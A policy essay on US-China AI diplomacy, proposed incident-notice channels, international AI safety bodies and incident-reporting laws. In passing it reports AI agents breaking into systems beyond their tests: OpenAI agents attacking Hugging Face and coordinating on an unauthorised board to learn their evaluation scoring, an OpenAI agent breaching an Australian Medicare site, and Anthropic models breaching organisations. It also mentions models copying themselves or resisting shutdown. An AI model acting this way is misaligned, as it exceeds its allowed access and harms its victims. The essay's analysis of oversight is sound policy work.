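Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised talks on AI when they met at Woodside in November 2023, and officials held the talks in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation arrived with high hopes. They said the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. China's public account of the meeting also mentioned its objections to American restrictions.

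The Americans disagreed about how to interpret what they had heard. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, took the lack of interest more or less at face value. He thought Chinese leaders cared less than Americans about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and so found talk of losing control of it rather abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that the Chinese were uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He pointed out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely.

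The meeting couldn't settle whether China was hiding a large AGI project, because a delegation that was hiding one would also have called the subject theoretical. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described to the Los Angeles Times a suspicion that China's stated focus on practical applications is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Sullivan said Chinese officials, for their part, tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap, which is understandable when the United States is ahead and is also restricting their chips.

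In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. News reports often describe this as a deal to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but under the official wording an AI system could still sift radar warnings or recommend targets.

The United States had already adopted this policy for its own weapons in 2022, so Beijing learned little from hearing it again, but Washington learned more because China had not previously made such a statement in public. The statement covered only intentions and there was no way to check it, though a leader who breaks a promise made jointly with another president does at least some damage to his own reputation. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two sides could agree on anything about AI.

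### Mythos and the return of talks

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but said the administration "didn't seem particularly interested". This changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A senior American official said at the time that nobody had yet decided what form the channel would take.

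Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who became the main American voice on the subject, explained Washington's willingness to talk by saying he doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading in AI, as reported in The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He made the competitive case in June, as Seth (2026) described in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

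A research centre at Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, crediting the Beijing summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. But four months passed before the governments announced a channel.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that negotiators discussed AI during economic and trade consultations just before Xi's September visit to Washington. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. Neither government's announcement of the September agreement includes the requirement that an incident threaten national security. Dropping that requirement nominally broadened the channel but left officials with no guidance on when to use it.

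The American government also set limits on what might follow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought even the modest September agreement might be close to the most the relationship could support.

### What has happened since September

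On 10 November, Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, and the Treasury released his prepared remarks the same day (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). The Straits Times reported that he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command, and that he confirmed they had agreed on a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

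In a year with few incidents, an exchange on testing would probably teach each side more than the incident channel would, because testers could explain what they look for in models that outsiders have not seen. But Bessent was describing a plan, and Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, reported him saying that the two countries were still establishing the dialogue.

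Under the September agreement, the next exchange was due by November. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. Xinhua's account on the State Council's website, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which says Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue.

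On trade, by comparison, officials held the first meeting of a new Board of Trade by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry publicly confirmed it within a week, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither government had publicly reported an equivalent session on AI by late November. Officials may have met privately, or may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. In either case, they have given outsiders no information with which to judge it.

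The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI is Trump's abbreviation for super intelligence. Bessent also said that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to start a war.

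Nobody can look up which one the leaders meant, because no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted. The leaders could have produced a text, since they issued a written declaration on nuclear risks with Russia on the same day. Because only one side has described the understanding, it is a poor source of common knowledge, and Washington can't be sure that Beijing would recognise Bessent's version.

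Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What an incident notice has to settle

The most useful model for an AI incident channel is probably the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both the United States and China have joined. Governments adopted it five months after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told the world nothing about the explosion until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. The table compares the convention's main provisions with rules that the two countries could adopt for AI. The AI rules are suggestions that neither government has proposed.

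| Question | Nuclear convention | Possible AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice? | A release of radioactive material that could matter to safety in another country | An AI agent enters outside computer systems without permission, or its developer loses control of it |
| How soon? | "Forthwith", with later updates | Within 24 hours of discovery, even if the cause is unknown, with an update after a week |
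| What does it contain? | Time, place, likely cause, size of the release and expected spread | Start time, systems affected, whether the agents are still active, and how to recognise and block them |
| Who receives it? | Named contacts, available at all hours | A named technical office in each capital, staffed day and night, with a route to the leaders |
| Who may see it? | Anyone, unless the sender marks it confidential | Defenders of affected systems, with no publication of security flaws until someone has fixed them |

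Experts disagree most about which incidents would trigger a report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a consultancy, suggested to VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI.

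Triolo's lower threshold would produce many more notices, and officials who receive a warning every week stop reading them carefully. But a channel that people use only in a catastrophe may not work when they need it, and regular minor notices would show whether the other side answers and how quickly. I would start with the lower threshold and raise it if the volume became unmanageable.

Deliberate attacks don't belong in an accident channel, since no government will report its own. The nuclear convention deals with a similar problem by letting each state decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Both militaries would almost certainly insist on the same exemption for AI.

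The deadline for reporting an incident should run from its discovery, and the sender shouldn't have to wait for an explanation. There is a precedent in a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, so an official could call before knowing what had happened.

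The choice of recipient can decide whether a channel works at all. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked "who sits at each end" of the new channel, and neither government has answered publicly. So far the Treasury has led on the American side, but a finance ministry is an odd recipient for technical details such as the network address of a misbehaving AI agent. Triolo recommended dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety bodies, while Sisson said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

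Triolo also thought that the channel's survival in a crisis would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A notice describing how an agent broke into a system may also help someone repeat the attack. The sender can reduce this danger by describing how to detect and block the agent while leaving out the flaw it used, but the receiver may then be unable to fix that flaw in its own systems. A government also can't send a notice about an incident unless its own companies have told it what happened.

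### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the American platform where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026, during an evaluation of the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August.

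Whether the United States would have had to tell China about the attack depends on what triggers the duty to report. The attack clearly qualifies under the rule in the table and under Triolo's. It probably fails Chan's test of serious physical or economic harm, and officials could argue for days about whether it threatened national security. A rule limited to cross-border harm would raise the further question of whether the agents had tampered with any Chinese files. Beijing would have had good reason to ask, because many Chinese developers publish their open-weight models on Hugging Face.

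If the rule in the table had been in force and OpenAI had reported promptly to Washington, the deadline would have run from Hugging Face's discovery, and Beijing might have received a first notice by about 17 July. That notice would have reported that somebody had broken into the platform, which Hugging Face had already announced. Beijing could have learned from the update, or from a new notice on 21 July, that the intruders were probably AI agents from an American company's test, and whether they were still active.

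That second message would have made a foreign intelligence operation a less likely explanation and given Chinese developers a reason to check whether their own test environments could contain a large group of agents. Both countries had an interest in that check, because a Chinese company that discovered the weakness through an incident of its own might have harmed Americans.

Much of the important information came later. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them, not to steal the answers. A notice sent in July could not have included these findings because nobody had yet done the investigation, and by the end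 of August the Chinese government could read them for free.

An incident channel gives a rival only a narrow view of conduct when something goes wrong. Even a perfect notice would have left out most of what a rival wants to know, including what OpenAI's next model could do, whether other American developers had had similar accidents, and whether the US military was interested in the technique.

### If the victim had been Chinese

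The channel would be much more useful if American agents had broken into Chinese systems. Something similar has already happened to an American ally, Australia, which said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

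Timing makes a great difference to how believable that assurance is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese analysts who discover an intrusion put the chance of a deliberate American attack at 40%. If Washington calls afterwards to say it was an accident, that is little better than a bare denial. If 95% of attackers would make that call, and every innocent government would, the estimate falls only to about 39%:

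(0.40 × 0.95) ÷ (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 1.00) = 0.38 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 39%

Now suppose that the American warning arrives before the Chinese have noticed anything. An attacker would hardly ever do that, since it would ruin the attack. If 5% of attackers would send such a warning, and half of innocent governments would know enough to send one in time, the estimate falls to about 6%:

(0.40 × 0.05) ÷ (0.40 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.50) = 0.02 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 6%

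This would not have worked in the July attack, because the victim announced the break-in four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. If the victim had been Chinese and the delay the same, the American message would have arrived after the announcement, when it was hardest to believe.

A late notice can still help if it contains something the other side can check. Washington could send the addresses the agents were using and a list of the systems they had entered, and Chinese engineers could compare these with their own records. It could also announce when OpenAI would shut the agents down, so the engineers could watch the activity stop. An attacker could do the same, but only by exposing its methods and giving up its access.

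## Which multilateral channels include China, and which do not?

The United States and China seldom take part in the same multilateral bodies for exchanging information about AI, so a direct line between the two governments matters more.

| Channel | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul summit statements, May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
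| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | Nominated an adviser | Declined to back it |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Voted for its members | Voted against its members |
| The Network | Not a member | Founding member |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Outside the G7; no company filed in the first round | In the G7; several companies filed |
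| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founder | Not a member |

China and the United States jointly backed only two of the nine channels, the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, and neither declaration requires anyone to disclose information about a model. China is absent from three of the other seven, and the United States stayed out of or opposed four.

The American gaps all date from after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. At the Paris summit the next month, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that China, France and India accepted. China's gaps are all in arrangements that the United States and its allies set up.

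### Was China invited to join the Network?

China was not invited to the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, according to Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* (2024). DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that a year earlier China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which promised to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety.

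China had not signed the Seoul statement that proposed the Network, and it had no national AI safety institute. These facts don't fully explain its exclusion, because Kenya was invited despite also lacking both, and Australia was invited although it had no institute at the time. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the San Francisco meeting, so the organisers were apparently willing to hear from Chinese scientists without including their government.

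American politics made an official invitation difficult. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, sent the meeting a recorded message about making sure the Chinese Communist Party did not get to "write the rules of the road", Time reported. Schumer didn't draw up the guest list, so his message is better evidence of the political opposition the organisers would have faced for inviting China than of why they didn't.

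Elmgren and Guest suggest that Chinese leaders might have hesitated to create an institute on a Western model because they feared the embarrassment of then being turned away from a Western-led group. If so, each side's caution could have justified the other's, because China would not create an institute without some hope of an invitation, and the organisers had no Chinese institute to invite. DigiChina calls the back story "unclear", and the public evidence doesn't show which side moved first.

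### Who would speak for China

In 2024 foreign AI safety institutes had no clear counterpart in China, because Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local organisation that hoped to become the national one. The Beijing group shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a visit from Britain's institute that October.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's self-declared counterpart to the safety institutes abroad (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Eight existing bodies launched it in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. Its Chinese name means "network", which describes it better than "association". By bringing together the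 main contenders for this role, the government avoided having to choose one.

CnAISDA has prominent leaders but few resources. Its leaders include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who has been its main public voice; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. An official from China's main economic planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it, though its exact relationship to the state remained unclear.

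The association could therefore tell foreigners what senior Chinese experts think, with some official approval. It could not carry out a joint test by itself, although Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT both have people who test models. There is also no sign that it can make a company such as DeepSeek hand over an unreleased model. Britain's institute also depends on companies' consent, but it has the staff to examine whatever they provide.

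An application to join the Network would also raise a legal problem. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations named. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers notes that the limits are unclear for a subject as technical as AI. An American official might reasonably ask a lawyer before sending BAAI a set of test questions. CnAISDA could deal with this by putting forward only Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT for technical work.

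### What China publishes at home

China discloses a fair amount about its AI without going through any international body, but most of it concerns rules and promises.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of the generative AI services that it has registered for public use. It had registered 302 by the end of 2024. Each entry gives the service's name, company, location and registration date. Before registering, a developer must test the service against a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers sampled must be acceptable under technical rules issued in 2024. The rules cover 31 risks, many of them about political content, discrimination and privacy. Since the public lists leave out the test results, an American analyst can learn that a product exists and has official approval, but not how capable it is.

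In December 2024, an industry alliance linked to CAICT released safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The text closely followed the promises that companies had made in Seoul. CnAISDA oversaw a slightly expanded version in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not sign it. Its absence might reflect a change of policy or something as minor as a missed deadline. AI Frontiers reported that, by October 2025, the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul promises hadn't fulfilled them, and it described compliance elsewhere as "patchy".

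Shanghai AI Laboratory has published more technical material. In July 2025 it released a framework for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation. The framework sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and lower "yellow lines" as early warnings. A companion report describes tests of Chinese and foreign models for abilities such as hacking, helping with biological weapons, deceiving people and copying themselves. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. The testers used Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so researchers elsewhere can follow their methods more easily. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the work as a sign that Chinese risk testing was converging with American and British practice.

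In November 2025, Concordia AI also began publishing regular comparisons of Chinese and foreign models. These cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, with scores for both what each model can do and how well its safeguards work.

The registration lists, the company commitments and the laboratory's framework therefore deal with policy and compliance. Only the Shanghai test reports and Concordia's comparisons measure capabilities, and they mostly cover models that foreign laboratories could also test. American testers can still learn from them which dangers Chinese testers look for and how skilled they are at finding them, which would be useful to know before proposing a joint exercise.

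Chinese AI executives sometimes reveal more in conversation than their companies do in formal reports. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of China's top laboratories had spoken openly about their shortage of computing power, and that some had said they might never catch up with the Americans. These executives are in a position to know, but their statements need some discounting because Beijing has previously won concessions in negotiations by stressing how far behind it was. However, executives also have to attract investors and engineers, which gives them good reason not to sound hopeless and makes their admissions more believable.

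### China's own organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's most ambitious attempt to build its own channel. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN Secretary-General present, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Others joined later, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reported that there were 38 founding states by November. The Business Times' *Waico* noted that no G7 or EU country was among the original signatories.

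The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify it. Russia's government approved the agreement later that month, according to Vesti, a Russian state news service. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reported that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gave the same date for Russia's decree, so it may have confused the two.

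Magliveras (2026), a legal analysis of the agreement, lists the organisation's planned functions as matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, training people, coordinating national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. Its work is limited to civilian AI. None of the listed functions requires a member to report an accident, submit a model for testing or reveal what its developers are building. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that membership would not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development. That should help the organisation recruit members, but if it demands little of them, it will probably learn little that they want to hide.

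WAICO may still produce useful information about how China's AI spreads abroad. If it arranges for a dozen African governments to use Chinese models in their hospitals and tax offices, its projects and standards should show where those models are used and on what terms. The United States could learn much of this from those governments without joining WAICO.

The low threshold for ratification could also make WAICO very small at first. Its council will need two-thirds of the members present to meet, and will decide by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. Magliveras warns that in an organisation of three, one vote in favour could be enough. With two members present, that would happen only if the other abstained, because if both voted, both would have to agree. China would have great influence in either case.

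Kenya is an exception to the division between the two camps because it belongs to the Network and, according to Magliveras, signed the WAICO agreement. Kenyan officials could bring the Network's testing guidance, which isn't secret, into discussions in Shanghai and report back on how Chinese experts received it. Neither side is likely to trust Kenya with secrets.

### Four explanations

Chinese officials usually explain their choices as support for the United Nations and for developing countries. CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), from the state broadcaster, presents WAICO as a response to calls from the Global South. China's vote for the UN panel and the list of countries that have joined WAICO fit this account. But China also sent delegations to Bletchley and Seoul and created CnAISDA to deal with foreign safety institutes, which shows that its interest extends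 beyond the UN. Elmgren and Guest conclude that China has shown a clear preference for keeping a seat in Western-led groups as well. In July 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, publicly urged China to set up an institute so that it could take part in the growing network.

Weak domestic testing helps explain why China had no obvious counterpart until 2025, and why that counterpart still has so little testing to draw on. It doesn't explain why the Network excluded China, since CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory were already testing models in 2024, and the Network admitted Kenya before Kenya had an institute.

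The evidence that the United States and its allies excluded China is stronger. China was missing from the first guest list, some American officials had reportedly opposed inviting it even to Bletchley, and the Hiroshima framework came from the G7, which does not include China. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. The September agreement has since shown that this opposition can give way when the White House wants a deal.

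Many people in Beijing also suspect that American calls for openness are meant to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, who made the remark about a trap, is American, but the Beijing economist Cui Fan has voiced a similar suspicion. In July 2026 Xi Jinping warned against stretching national security too far in AI, which The Business Times read as a rebuke to American policy. According to the BBC, Fu Ying argued in Paris in 2025 that open-source models gave people a better chance of finding problems, and that the secrecy of the big American companies made people nervous. By her account, China's leading developers were already more transparent than those companies.

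China has generally joined bodies that ask for little information and stayed out of those that ask for more. The summit declarations, the Safety Report, the UN panel and WAICO don't require it to disclose anything about a particular model, while the Network runs joint tests and the Hiroshima framework includes detailed questions for companies. Suspicion could be the main cause of this pattern, but exclusion would also produce it, because Washington and its allies control the bodies that ask for more.

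The Network could test the two explanations with little effort by inviting CnAISDA to a joint exercise on an open-weight model. If China accepted, exclusion would look like the better explanation for its absence so far. If China refused an invitation that came without humiliating conditions, that would suggest that suspicion or rivalry within China was the larger obstacle.

### What scientists can carry between governments

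Chinese and Western scientists have also been meeting unofficially. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023 and has since met in Beijing, Venice and, in July 2025, Shanghai. The participants are mostly senior academics and former officials. They have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi from China. BAAI has been closely involved, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*.

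The meetings produce joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy itself without human approval or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. These statements show which limits experts on both sides would defend in public, though they reveal nothing secret.

The dialogues also seem to influence documents closer to the Chinese government. CnAISDA's founding document, from February 2025, calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, and Shanghai AI Laboratory organised its framework around red and yellow lines. The dialogues may not have caused either, since Western developers were using similar ideas by then. But Yao, Xue and Zeng took part in the dialogues and are among CnAISDA's leaders, so they could have brought the ideas to CnAISDA themselves.

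Western participants have less access to people in power than Chinese participants do. Bengio is Canadian, and Hinton is British and Canadian. Russell teaches at an American university but has no role in the Trump administration comparable to Xue's as an adviser to China's cabinet. Ideas from the dialogues may therefore reach officials in Beijing more easily than those in Washington. Including a former American national security official would help correct this, provided the official still had access to the White House.

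Academics also can disclose little about frontier developers' unreleased models, because few have seen them and those who have are usually bound by confidentiality agreements. Meetings that include companies could go further. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023, with the knowledge of the White House and of the British and Chinese governments. In such meetings, company scientists can explain why a safety test failed or which warning signs they now look for. But they might break the law or lose their jobs if they revealed what the next model could do, so they are least free to discuss the capabilities that worry a rival most.

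## Do governments know enough about their own AI developers to inform others?

A government can warn a rival about an AI accident only if someone has told the government about it. Otherwise, its officials can truthfully deny knowing of one, but they will sound the same as officials who are hiding an accident.

Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese analysts see a 40% chance that an American developer has had a serious accident in the past three months. Washington reports that it knows of none, and the analysts are certain that it is being honest. If American officials hear about 90% of such accidents, the analysts should lower their estimate to about 6%. If officials hear about only 20%, the analysts should lower it only to about 35%. An honest report from a government that hears about few accidents is therefore hardly more informative than a denial from a government that would lie. If the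 accident later comes to light, Beijing will also have good reason to wonder whether Washington was honest.

### Ninety-seven days

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, and it retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened after the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament in November. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

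| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency | 88 |
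| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| 24 September (23 September in New York) | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in New York, tells the public | 97 |

The last date comes from SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Albanese's own figure for OpenAI's delay is 84 days, counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

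For more than half of this time, OpenAI itself may not have known about the breach. Its staff found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company then knew for at least 29 days before it told Australia. The Australian government took nine more days to inform its leaders, partly because OpenAI had written to a public tip-off inbox. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

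The victim apparently noticed nothing until the email arrived. This weakens the case for using complaints from victims in place of inspections, as is largely done in trade. Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

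OpenAI published a policy on reporting misbehaviour by its models on 16 September, together with six incident reports. None covered the Medicare breach, although the company had known about it for at least a month. Tom's Hardware points out that cases involving a third party go on OpenAI's "Slow Track", under which the company promises a first notice "as soon as possible" but sets no date. Giving the victim time to repair its systems is a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the victim.

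OpenAI probably broke no Australian law, according to government sources cited in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. The government plans new AI safety legislation for 2027.

### What each government can demand

The table lists the main ways governments can learn about frontier developers. Its computing thresholds refer to the total number of operations used to train a model.

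| Government | What it can learn | Deadline | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | How unreleased models perform in tests | Up to 30 days' access before the developer shares the model with other partners | No |
| California | Critical safety incidents involving models above 10^26 operations | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents at large frontier developers | 72 hours | Yes |
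| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most capable models, presumed to be those above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Yes, apart from the code |
| China | Serious cybersecurity incidents | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Yes |
| United Kingdom | How unreleased models perform in tests | None | No |

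The American federal government relies on AI developers' consent to test their models. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test theirs before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. But Congress has never given CAISI a permanent legal basis.

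President Trump added a second voluntary scheme in June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing such a model with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorize compulsory licensing.

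Trump administration officials finished designing the AI framework in August but would not say what it contained, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of campaigners asked Trump to publish it. They were concerned about accountability at home, but the secrecy also affects other countries. A foreign government that doesn't know what Washington has arranged to be told about can't judge what it means when Washington has heard of no problem.

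In late September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives both sets of findings. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the whole accord is voluntary. In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These safeguards could be useful, but problems are reported to company directors, and the government depends on the directors to pass that information on.

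California's frontier AI law has required developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but the Medicare breach probably would not have qualified. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the other kinds of incident it lists, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, don't obviously fit either. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Australia. The office may forward such reports to Washington but doesn't have to.

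Illinois has gone further than the other two states by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. All three laws may be short-lived, because the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would replace them with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Bills in Congress

By the start of December 2026, Congress had not required frontier developers to report incidents to the federal government, though members had proposed several ways to do so.

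The most direct proposal is a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June. It would require developers to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about events such as a model resisting shutdown or someone stealing its trained parameters. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours. The announcement, carried in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, states that the United States has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". Moran was promoting his own bill, but nothing in the federal schemes above contradicts his claim.

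A Senate bill from October would have the Pentagon write reporting requirements for its large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. A House bill from November would make developers give the NSA access to the most powerful models before release, along with details of their training and safety tests. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, and that the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lawmakers who wrote the FRONTIER Act have disagreed over a new version with wider incident reporting.

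Democrats will control both houses from January, and many of them campaigned on AI. To pass a law, they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore expects more bills but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Brussels, Beijing and London

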